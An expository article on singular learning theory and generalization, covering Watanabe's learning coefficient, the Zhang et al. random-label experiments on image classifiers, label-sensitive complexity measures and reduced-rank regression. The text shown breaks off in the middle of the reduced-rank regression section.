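# Random labels and the role of the data in singular learning theory's account of generalization

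## Generalization, random labels and the learning coefficient

Generalization is a model's ability to predict well on examples it was not trained on. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around the turn of the century, is a theory of generalization for models with redundant parameters, such as neural networks. It relates the error of a Bayesian learner to the learning coefficient, a number that measures how much of the parameter space gives nearly the best predictions. The learning coefficient depends on both the data and the network, and defenders and critics of the theory disagree about how much its dependence on the data explains.

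A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets so that the outputs match the labels in a set of examples. Large networks can match any labels at all. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image classifiers to zero error on randomly assigned labels, and gave a construction with only 2n + d parameters that fits every labeling of n points in d dimensions. Random labels bear no relation to the inputs, so fitting them must rely on memorization (*Memorization in image classification*, 2026), which gives no better than chance accuracy on new inputs. The puzzle is that a network with this capacity could also memorize the real labels and fail on new images, yet it does not fail. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by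 the variety of labelings that a class of functions can fit, and the bound is useless for a class that can fit every labeling. The class is also the same whether the labels are real or random, so no measure of the class alone can distinguish the two cases.

### The Bayesian learner

Suppose inputs x come from a distribution q(x) and each label y comes from a distribution q(y|x). The learner does not know q(y|x), which is called the true distribution, or the truth. The model is a family of candidate distributions p(y|x,w), one for each parameter w. The truth is realizable if some w reproduces it exactly.

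Given n training examples, the likelihood of w is the probability that the model with parameters w assigns to all n labels. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by n:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameter settings fixed before seeing any data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood exp(−nLₙ(w)) and rescaling gives the posterior. The learner predicts with the average of p(y|x,w) over the posterior, rather than with a single w. The Bayes generalization error Gₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to this averaged prediction, averaged over inputs. It measures the extra loss per new example that comes from not knowing the truth, and is zero when the prediction is perfect.

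One more quantity carries most of the theory. The free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw,

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the training labels. Lower is better. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) rewrites it as a sum of two terms: the posterior average of nLₙ(w), and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A learner pays the first for fitting the labels badly, and the second for having to move a long way from the prior in order to fit them well.

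### Counting good parameters

Let L(w) be the expected loss on fresh data from the truth, let w₀ be a setting that minimizes it, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss. Now fix a small tolerance ε and ask how much prior probability falls on settings with K(w) ≤ ε. Call this volume V(ε). It shrinks to zero with ε, and under conditions that come with the theorems it always does so in the same form:

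V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity, which adds a logarithmic correction, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so good settings are plentiful even under a strict tolerance.

Two loss functions of the same two parameters can have different values of λ. Take the square on which w₁ and w₂ both run from −1 to 1, with a uniform prior. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. If the excess loss is (w₁w₂)², it vanishes along both axes, and the good settings form a cross whose arms narrow away from the center. Integration gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square and the cross about 5.6%, roughly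 700 times as much. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, which is one bit for the disc and about half a bit for the cross.

Elementary geometry is not enough to find λ and m for most losses. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, by which a change of coordinates can turn any analytic K, near its zeros, into a product of even powers, with the coordinate uⱼ raised to the power 2kⱼ. The change of coordinates also stretches volume, and together with the prior this contributes a factor in which uⱼ has some power hⱼ. Each coordinate then has a ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. The cross is already a product, with k = 1 and h =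 0 for both parameters, so both ratios are 1/2, giving λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the disc, the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and stretches area by |u₁|. The only ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The disc illustrates what statisticians call a regular model, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction from a single minimum. With d parameters, the good settings fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and complexity depends only on the number of parameters. In neural networks, different parameters can give the same predictions. In the standard example, given by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, all the weights leaving a hidden unit are zero, so the weights entering it can take any value without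 changing the output. The best settings then form curves and surfaces, often crossing one another, and the model is singular. As long as the prior is positive on these best settings, λ is at most d/2 and can be far smaller. Where the best settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, λ is half the number of independent directions perpendicular to the surface.

### Watanabe's two formulas

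The learning coefficient earns its name from two results about what happens as the number of examples n grows. The first concerns the free energy:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The second concerns the expected generalization error when the truth is realizable:

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n)

A volume appears in the first formula because a sample of n examples gives almost no evidence against settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, and all but rules out settings whose excess loss is much larger. The integral in the free energy is therefore close to exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times the prior volume V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives the terms λ log n and −(m − 1) log log n. An exact identity, which Watanabe also states, links the second formula to the first. Apart from a constant that depends only on the truth, the expected generalization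 error after n examples equals the expected rise in free energy when one more example is added. From n to n + 1, λ log n rises by about λ/n.

Both results require that the examples are independent draws from the truth, that the parameters lie in a bounded closed set, and that the loss is an analytic function of them, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. They also require a condition on noise called relatively finite variance. The log-probabilities that the best setting and w give an example must differ by an amount whose average square is at most a constant times K(w). This holds automatically if the truth is realizable or the model is regular. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data, though they add that the theory's conditions are sufficient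 and not always necessary. When the condition holds but no setting reproduces the truth, λ/n is only the part of the error that more data removes. The rest is fixed and equals the divergence between the truth and the best the model can do.

A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so with 50,000 examples λ/n is 10. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of only log 10, or about 2.3, so the formula is evidently not predictive at that sample size. If a model of the same size had λ = 500, λ/n would be 0.01. Neither figure describes a real network, and the formulas are asymptotic, with no guarantee about how large n must be for them to be accurate. But the difference between the figures shows that parameter count alone does not determine whether a large model will generalize.

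### One network, many coefficients

The learning coefficient λ depends on the model, the truth and the prior, not on the network alone. The excess loss K(w) compares the model with the truth, so the volume V(ε), and therefore λ, changes with the truth as well. Watanabe makes this dependence explicit and concludes that, because the truth is unknown, we cannot simply put λ into the free energy formula for a real dataset.

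The effect appears even in a model with one parameter, w, which lies between −2 and 2. The model predicts y = w²x plus Gaussian noise. If the true slope is 0, the excess loss is proportional to w⁴, the good settings form an interval of width proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. If the true slope is 1, the loss is approximately quadratic near each of the two solutions, w = 1 and w = −1, and λ = 1/2. By the second formula, a Bayesian learner's error is twice as large in the second case for the same large number of examples, even though the model and the prior are the same. The prior can also affect λ. Jeffreys' prior, a classical choice meant to be neutral, is zero at the singular settings, and in singular models it raises λ to at least d/2.

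This dependence is singular learning theory's answer to the puzzle of random labels. Changing the labels changes the truth, which gives a new K and possibly a very different λ, even though the network is the same. The new truth depends on how the experimenter makes the labels. With fresh random labels, each example's label is drawn independently and uniformly, so the truth is the same uniform distribution at every input. With a fixed random table, each possible input is permanently assigned one randomly chosen label, so the truth is a deterministic function without regularity.

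### Fit against complexity, region by region

A network's parameter space contains many different ways of doing a task, some accurate and elaborate, others cruder. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, compares them by cutting the prior into finitely many pieces, each covering one region of the space. Region k has its own best setting w_k and its own coefficient λ_k, and its free energy is about

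n L(w_k) + λ_k log n

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the exponential of minus its free energy, so nearly all of the posterior probability is in the regions where the free energy is smallest. The free energy of the whole model is therefore, to leading order, the smallest of the regional free energies.

The two terms grow at different speeds, so the outcome depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01 per example. The better fit counts for the second region by 0.01n, and the extra complexity counts against it by 40 log n. The posterior favors the less accurate region up to about 43,000 examples, where the two terms balance, and then jumps to the more accurate one. Watanabe calls this jump a phase transition. If two regions fit equally well, the posterior favors the one with the smaller coefficient, and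 does so more strongly as data accumulate. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ multiplies the odds by 10,000², or a hundred million.

These figures leave out the constant terms. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the same formula to learning from rewards, notes that those terms include the prior's contribution, which can be significant when n is small. Watanabe cautions that the region with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest generalization error. The posterior's automatic trade-off between fit and complexity is therefore not guaranteed to be the best one for prediction.

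### Measuring the coefficient around one solution

Training produces a single setting of the weights, ŵ, and it is natural to ask how complex ŵ is.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition within a small ball around a minimum of the expected loss. The volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within a given tolerance of the minimum shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, and the LLC is the exponent of that shrinkage. The whole model's learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among its best settings. LLCs also depend on the true distribution, and *Patterning* (2026) stresses that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum.

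Exact values exist only for a few kinds of model, so in practice researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The method goes back to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which showed how to estimate λ without knowing the truth. Lau and colleagues adapted it to a single trained solution:

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − loss at ŵ), with β = 1/log n

The sampler starts at ŵ and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss of a small batch of examples, a pull back toward ŵ, and random noise. The factor β weakens the push, so the sampler moves further from ŵ than it would under the ordinary posterior. If the loss hardly rises as the weights move, λ̂ is small. The scaling follows from the volume formula. When m = 1, the excess loss t among the samples has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), and the average of nβt under that density is exactly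 λ.

The estimate λ̂ comes from a finite dataset and a finite run of an approximate sampler, while the theoretical λ comes from a limit. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the pull toward ŵ leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable settings. Their estimates agree well with theory in deep linear networks, where the true values are available, but they had no true value to check against for the image network ResNet18. They recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than interpreting a single estimate on its own.

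### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Everything so far concerns a learner that averages over a posterior, but engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and lists the link to gradient descent as an open problem. SGD would approximate Bayesian inference if its noise were equal in all directions and the loss had no degenerate directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that neither condition holds for neural networks, and that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue for a looser connection, in which SGD settles locally into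 a modified posterior that favors the regions it can reach. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance for SGD to prefer singular solutions, but cites growing evidence that it does. He also supplies part of a mechanism by showing that, for an idealized version of SGD with equal noise in all directions, the candidate limiting motion along the set of perfect fits drifts toward points with smaller local coefficients. That analysis holds the training set fixed and shrinks the learning rate, whereas Watanabe's formulas let the data grow, and nobody has yet rigorously connected the two.

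## Image classifiers trained on true and on random labels

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train networks on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square and belonging to one of ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on CIFAR-10, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They trained the full-size Inception V3 on ImageNet.

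They then repeated the training on altered copies of the data. In one copy, they replaced every label with a random class. In a series of others, they changed each label to a random class with a probability p that varied between copies. In the remaining copies, they altered the images by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranging the pixels of each image differently, or replacing the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the photographs. They kept the random labels fixed throughout training and used the same learning rate schedule and other settings as for the original data.

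The table gives the CIFAR-10 results without explicit regularization, the usual methods for discouraging overfitting. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
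| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The choice of architecture changes test accuracy by up to 35 points with true labels but makes no difference with random labels. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels without having its settings tuned for the task. Its test accuracy was then 0.11%, where chance is 0.1%. The same network reached 59.80% test accuracy when trained on true labels without regularization.

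Random labels slowed training only by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on these experiments. The loss took longer to start falling, but once it did, the networks converged quickly. They fitted noise images, and images whose pixels had been scrambled separately for each image, sooner than they fitted photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because photographs of the same class resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them arbitrary different labels, whereas noise images lie further apart.

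The inputs therefore matter even when the labels carry no information. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) followed this up by first training a VGG16 network on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images and then training it further on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the network had evidently learned something about the images, though not a rule for labeling new ones. *Memorization in image classification* compares networks that have memorized the same random labels from different starting weights, and finds that they agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen ones.

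In the graded series between the two extremes, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every value of p, while the test error rose steadily toward 90% as p approached 1. A single network can therefore learn the pattern in the intact labels and memorize the corrupted ones at the same time.

### Regularization does not account for the difference

Zhang and colleagues tested whether three common kinds of regularization keep a network from memorizing when the labels are real. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation trains on cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the images.

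Removing weight decay and augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing weight decay, augmentation and dropout lowered Inception V3's accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times chance. Most of the networks could still memorize random labels with regularization on. With weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and the smaller MLP reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. With augmentation, Inception fitted more than 99% of the random labels after longer training and a change to one setting. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

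Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization can improve generalization but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Regularization could still be implicit, if SGD is more likely to reach some of the perfect fits than others.

### A small network that fits any labels

The construction with 2n + d parameters, which fits every labeling of n distinct points, is a network with one hidden layer. It computes

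c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(⟨a,x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

The vector a has d entries and turns each input into a single number ⟨a,x⟩. We choose a so that no two inputs get the same number, and sort the inputs by that number. We then place each threshold bⱼ just below input j's number and above the previous input's. Hidden unit j is then zero on all earlier inputs and positive on input j. We can therefore choose w₁ to fit the first input's label, then w₂ to fit the second's without changing the output on the first, and so on.

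Suppose three inputs sit at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Fitting the first input means 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. Fitting the second means 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third similarly gives w₃ = 10. The network now fits all three labels exactly, but at x = 4 it outputs 7, even though every training label is 0 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, so d = 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 parameters. The smallest network in the table has nearly twelve times as many. The constructed network has a very different shape, with 50,000 hidden units in a single layer, but Zhang and colleagues also show how to make it narrower by adding layers.

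### Why a measure that ignores the labels cannot explain the results

The classical bounds have the form

test error ≤ training error + penalty,

where the penalty grows with some measure of complexity and shrinks as the number of examples increases. Suppose that the measure depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the images. Randomizing the labels changes none of these, so the penalty is the same number in both runs. In the random-label run, Inception has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%, so a valid bound must have a penalty of at least 0.9. The true-label run has the same penalty. For a network whose actual error is 14%, the bound then guarantees only that the error is below some figure no better than 90%, which is what guessing achieves.

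The argument assumes that the bound holds for any distribution of labels, as standard bounds do. It does not depend on knowing how complexity works, so any measure that takes the same value in both runs fails.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of binary classifiers can label in every possible way. It gives a useful bound on generalization error only when it is well below the number of training examples. A few successful runs on random labels strongly suggest that a network's VC dimension is too large for this, though they don't prove that the network can fit every labeling.

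Rademacher complexity is closer to the experiment itself. It is the average, over random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, of the best agreement that any function h in the class can reach:

R̂ = E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the function class can fit nearly all random labels, R̂ is close to 1. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad et al., 2026) gives the corresponding bound for binary classification. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most the training error plus R̂ plus 3√(log(2/δ)/2n). When R̂ is near 1, this bound is near or above 1, so it barely constrains the test error, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Rademacher complexity depends on the images xᵢ but not on their labels, which are all that differs between the two runs.

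Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, not of the class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable if, for every dataset, replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example only slightly. Because this is a worst case over all datasets, it doesn't depend on the labels in any particular one, so it cannot explain why a network generalizes when trained on true labels but not on random ones. Two of Zhang's co-authors, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had helped derive a generalization bound for SGD from uniform stability shortly before.

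The same reasoning rules out the learning coefficient of a regular model, because it is d/2 for every realizable true distribution. It does not rule out the learning coefficient of a singular model, which can change with the true distribution.

Many quantities depend on the labels and so avoid the argument from random labels, but few of them predict test error. Zhang and colleagues give an example using MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training. They used a kernel method, which fits the labels exactly by solving linear equations and picks the solution with the smallest norm, or overall size of the weights. On the raw images the norm was about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a standard preprocessing step the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The norm depends on the labels, but here the larger norm went with the smaller error. They concluded that nobody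 had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. There is a separate dispute about whether a measure's dependence on the data explains anything or just leaves a different fact to be explained.

### Measures that respond to the labels

Researchers have since found several properties of trained image networks that differ between true and random labels. An early example is the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next-highest score. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports that once the weights are rescaled to a standard size, margins on the training images are much smaller with random labels. A network trained on random labels can reach a training loss similar to that of one trained on true labels by having larger weights instead of separating the classes widely. Margins can be computed from training data alone, but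 this comparison only distinguishes the two kinds of run and doesn't provide a formula for the test error.

*Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) proposes its own measure, evaluated on a trained network and a set of inputs. The value was lower with true labels than with random ones for both VGG16 and the larger ResNet101, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With true labels, both architectures had higher values on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, as one might expect of harder images, but with random labels ResNet101 had a higher value on MNIST. The paper acknowledges that comparing values across datasets may not be entirely sensible.

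Another approach is to study the space of images instead of the weights. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) takes random flat slices through image space and measures how many dimensions a slice needs to reach images that the network confidently assigns to a given class. A network trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels needed slices with more dimensions than one trained on the true labels, so its regions of confidence had fewer dimensions. Memorization accompanies a lower dimension here but higher values in the measures of weights below, so dimension alone does not show which network is simpler.

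**Effective dimension.** Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, tried to count the parameters that are active in a trained network. Their starting point is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. In the form they used for their experiments, the local effective dimension is

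Σᵢ log(1 + κμᵢ) / log κ, with κ = γn/(2π log n),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix after normalization and γ is a constant. With n = 60,000 and γ = 1, κ is about 868. A direction with μ = 1 then counts as almost exactly one parameter, and a direction with μ = 0.0001 counts as about a hundredth of one.

The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers, with about 100,000 parameters for MNIST and ten million for CIFAR-10. They randomized 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the labels and repeated each run ten times. On both datasets, the effective dimension as a share of all parameters rose along with the test error. The series had no run with 0% randomization, so it shows a trend only among corrupted datasets. In a separate experiment with true labels, both the share and the error fell as the networks grew. The effective dimension itself may still have risen, because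 the total number of parameters was growing.

Calculating the effective dimension requires no test labels. Abbas and colleagues also prove a bound on the generalization error, which would make their measure more than a correlate of that error. But the theorem concerns a small ball around a fixed point in parameter space, while training chooses the point by fitting the sample, so applying the theorem to trained networks takes a further argument. The theorem also assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere, which excludes the degenerate directions that make neural networks singular, although they mention in a footnote that one can relax this assumption. They evaluated the bound at sample sizes from 500,000 to ten million, well above the 60,000 images in MNIST. Their experiments show only that effective dimension and error are correlated.

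In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured something closer to the volume V(ε) of singular learning theory. They started from a trained network and moved its weights in a random direction until its predictions had changed by a set amount, usually a divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, weighted by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. This weighted volume is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights fall in the region. Random directions tend to miss the region's longest extensions, so the plain method greatly underestimates the volume. They reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the optimizer already stores.

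They trained a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and made it overfit without using random labels, by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images. This poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalized worse. It had a larger volume than the normal network early in training but a smaller one by the end. The order changed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's errors on the validation images and on the poison set also began to diverge strongly.

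The main measurement used 1,024 held-out images, but Scherlis and Belrose found the same difference on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The method compares a network with altered versions of itself, so it needs no labels. It does not predict an error rate, and the evidence on images comes from comparing a normal network with a poisoned one.

A smaller volume also doesn't necessarily mean a larger learning coefficient. Leaving the logarithm aside, V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, so a volume can be small because λ is large or because the constant c is small. For tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats, the measured volume grew roughly as ε^(d/2), as in a regular model, so over that range the two networks seem to differ in c and not in λ. Scherlis and Belrose note that measured learning coefficients are well below d/2. They suspect the discrepancy comes from measuring divergence from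 the trained network instead of loss, or from the Gaussian prior, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the random-label experiment and examined each layer's weight matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Yunis divided them by their sum and took the entropy of the result, which is called the effective rank. Four equal singular values give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17.

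In an MLP, in VGG and in an LSTM (a recurrent network for sequences), the middle layers had a lower effective rank with true labels than with random ones. With true labels, the leading directions of neighboring layers also stayed aligned throughout training, while with random labels the alignment appeared and then faded. The alignment result was weaker in VGG, and the LSTM never fitted its random labels perfectly. Yunis suggests that the low rank comes from structure that real classes share. Effective rank takes the least computation of these measures because it uses only the final weights and no data. However, it only correlates with generalization, and the relationship is not simple, because pushing the rank too low with heavy weight decay makes performance collapse.

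A network that learns to generalize from true labels can also learn features that identify individual training images. Becker and colleagues attached an extra output layer to an image network and trained only that layer to predict random labels, while the rest of the network learned the true classes. On ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the training images' random labels. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so its success depended on features the network had learned from the true labels.

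They then penalized the network for making the random labels predictable. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, even a small penalty lowered test accuracy. Their explanation is that memorizing helps when the training set contains too few examples of some kinds of image. Measuring random-label accuracy requires only the training images, but a lower value can mean either a better or a worse classifier.

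### The learning coefficient on digit images

None of these quantities is λ. The LLC estimates that bear most directly on the present question come from experiments on MNIST.

One informal project varied the difficulty of the task by training a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with about 120,000 parameters, on nine versions of MNIST. The easiest version contained only the digits 0 and 1, the next added 2, and so on up to all ten digits. The number of training images stayed the same, and results were averaged over five runs. The estimate λ̂ rose roughly linearly with the number of classes. For all ten digits it was comparable to published estimates for networks ten times larger, so λ̂ evidently did not depend on the parameter count alone.

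The convolutional network usually had the lower λ̂. The project's author suggested that its architecture already contains some of what the task requires, since its filters suit images. This fits the theory, in which λ depends on the model and the truth together. But all the labels were correct, and adding a digit also added new images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. Badly chosen sampling settings also produced negative or very large values of λ̂. The estimates use training data, and the project did not test whether they predict error.

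A second MNIST experiment, described in *Interpreting Complexity*, did include wrong labels. A small network trained on digits, 10% of them deliberately mislabeled, learned the wrong labels almost perfectly and still did well on ordinary test images. The post then splits the LLC estimate into one value per training example by applying the formula for λ̂ to the loss on that example alone. Mislabeled digits had markedly higher values than correctly labeled ones. A linear classifier identified the mislabeled digits with more than 95% accuracy from the record of how each example's loss changed during sampling.

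Because the training loss is an average over examples, λ̂ is the average of these individual values, so it should probably rise with the share of wrong labels. This is an extrapolation, because each value depends on the whole network, and a network trained entirely on random labels would have different weights. The experiment shows that λ̂ can help locate memorized examples in a training set, but not that it predicts how a network will do on new images.

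As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimated learning coefficient (λ̂) for a whole image network trained on random labels. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* directly compares networks that generalize with networks that memorize, but on arithmetic rather than images. The claim that random labels give image classifiers a larger learning coefficient is therefore inferred from theory and related measurements.

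Such a measurement would be easy to make but hard to interpret. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, each training image has one random label, so the same dataset could have come from a process that draws a fresh random label each time an image is sampled or from a table that gives each image a fixed random label. In either case, a network that has memorized the training labels makes confident predictions on new images but is right only as often as chance. Shrinking its output weights would make those predictions less confident and lower its expected loss. The memorizing network is therefore not at a minimum of the expected loss, where the LLC is defined. An estimate made there would describe the shape of the training loss around the memorized solution, but its size would not determine λ for either truth.

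## A matrix model whose learning coefficient is known for every target

Nobody can yet calculate the learning coefficient λ of an image classifier, but reduced-rank regression is simple enough that mathematicians have found λ for every target the model can represent. We can therefore keep the model fixed, vary the target and see exactly how λ changes.

The model predicts N outputs from M inputs:

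y = BAx + noise

The matrix A turns the M inputs into H intermediate values, B turns those into N outputs, and each output has independent standard Gaussian noise. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) describes this model as a three-layer neural network without nonlinearity. Its parameters are the entries of A and B, so d = H(M + N).

The truth has the same form, with a fixed matrix C in place of BA. The rank r of C is the number of independent weighted sums of the inputs that the outputs depend on. If r = 0, C is zero and the outputs are pure noise. If r = 1, every output is a multiple of the same weighted sum, plus noise. The product BA can have any rank up to H, so the truth is realizable whenever r ≤ H.

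The excess loss K is half the average squared length of (BA − C)x. According to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), λ depends on C only through its rank. Aoyagi (2025) shows in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* that K lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance between BA and C. The input distribution therefore affects the constant c in the volume formula but not the exponent λ. The exception is when all the inputs lie in a subspace with fewer than M dimensions, which has the same effect as reducing M.

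### The formula and an example

Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ and m for every combination of M, N, H and r:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, M + N + H + r even | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8 | 1 |
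| None of these, M + N + H + r odd | The same, plus 1/8 | 2 |

A model with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden units has 40 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 20. For r = 1, the sum M + N + H + r is 23, which is odd, so the formula gives λ = (2 × 3 × 20 − 0 − 9 + 1)/8 = 14. The values of λ for the other ranks are calculated in the same way. The last column gives λ/n for n = 1,000, which is the predicted Bayes generalization error in nats.

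| True rank r | λ | m | Predicted error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 9.5 | 1 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 0.0140 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 0.0180 |
| Regular model with 40 parameters | 20 | 1 | 0.0200 |

The first three rows have the same model, prior and number of examples, yet the predicted error nearly doubles from the first to the third. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the complexity of a model class relative to the true distribution, and the same 40 parameters have a different complexity in each of these rows. Pure noise has the smallest λ because a Bayesian learner only has to learn that the inputs have no effect.

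This ordering depends on the learner being Bayesian. Pure noise is the easiest of the three targets for a Bayesian learner but the hardest for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters with the lowest training loss. *Generalization Performance of Subspace Bayes Approach in Linear Neural Networks* (2006) notes that Bayesian estimation generalizes better than maximum likelihood in models whose parameters the data cannot determine. With a noise target, maximum likelihood keeps the two strongest chance patterns in the sample, and a standard approximation from random-matrix theory gives an error of about 26/n. With a rank-2 target, its error is about 18/n, the same as the Bayesian learner's.

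### Why a lower rank leaves more good settings

We can recover all three values of λ by counting the directions in which the weights can move without changing BA.

When r = 2, the target needs both hidden units. Given one solution, we get all the others by multiplying the two hidden values by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix and applying its inverse before the output weights. That matrix has four entries, so the solutions form a smooth four-dimensional surface in the 40-dimensional parameter space. The loss rises quadratically in the other 36 directions, so λ = 36/2 = 18.

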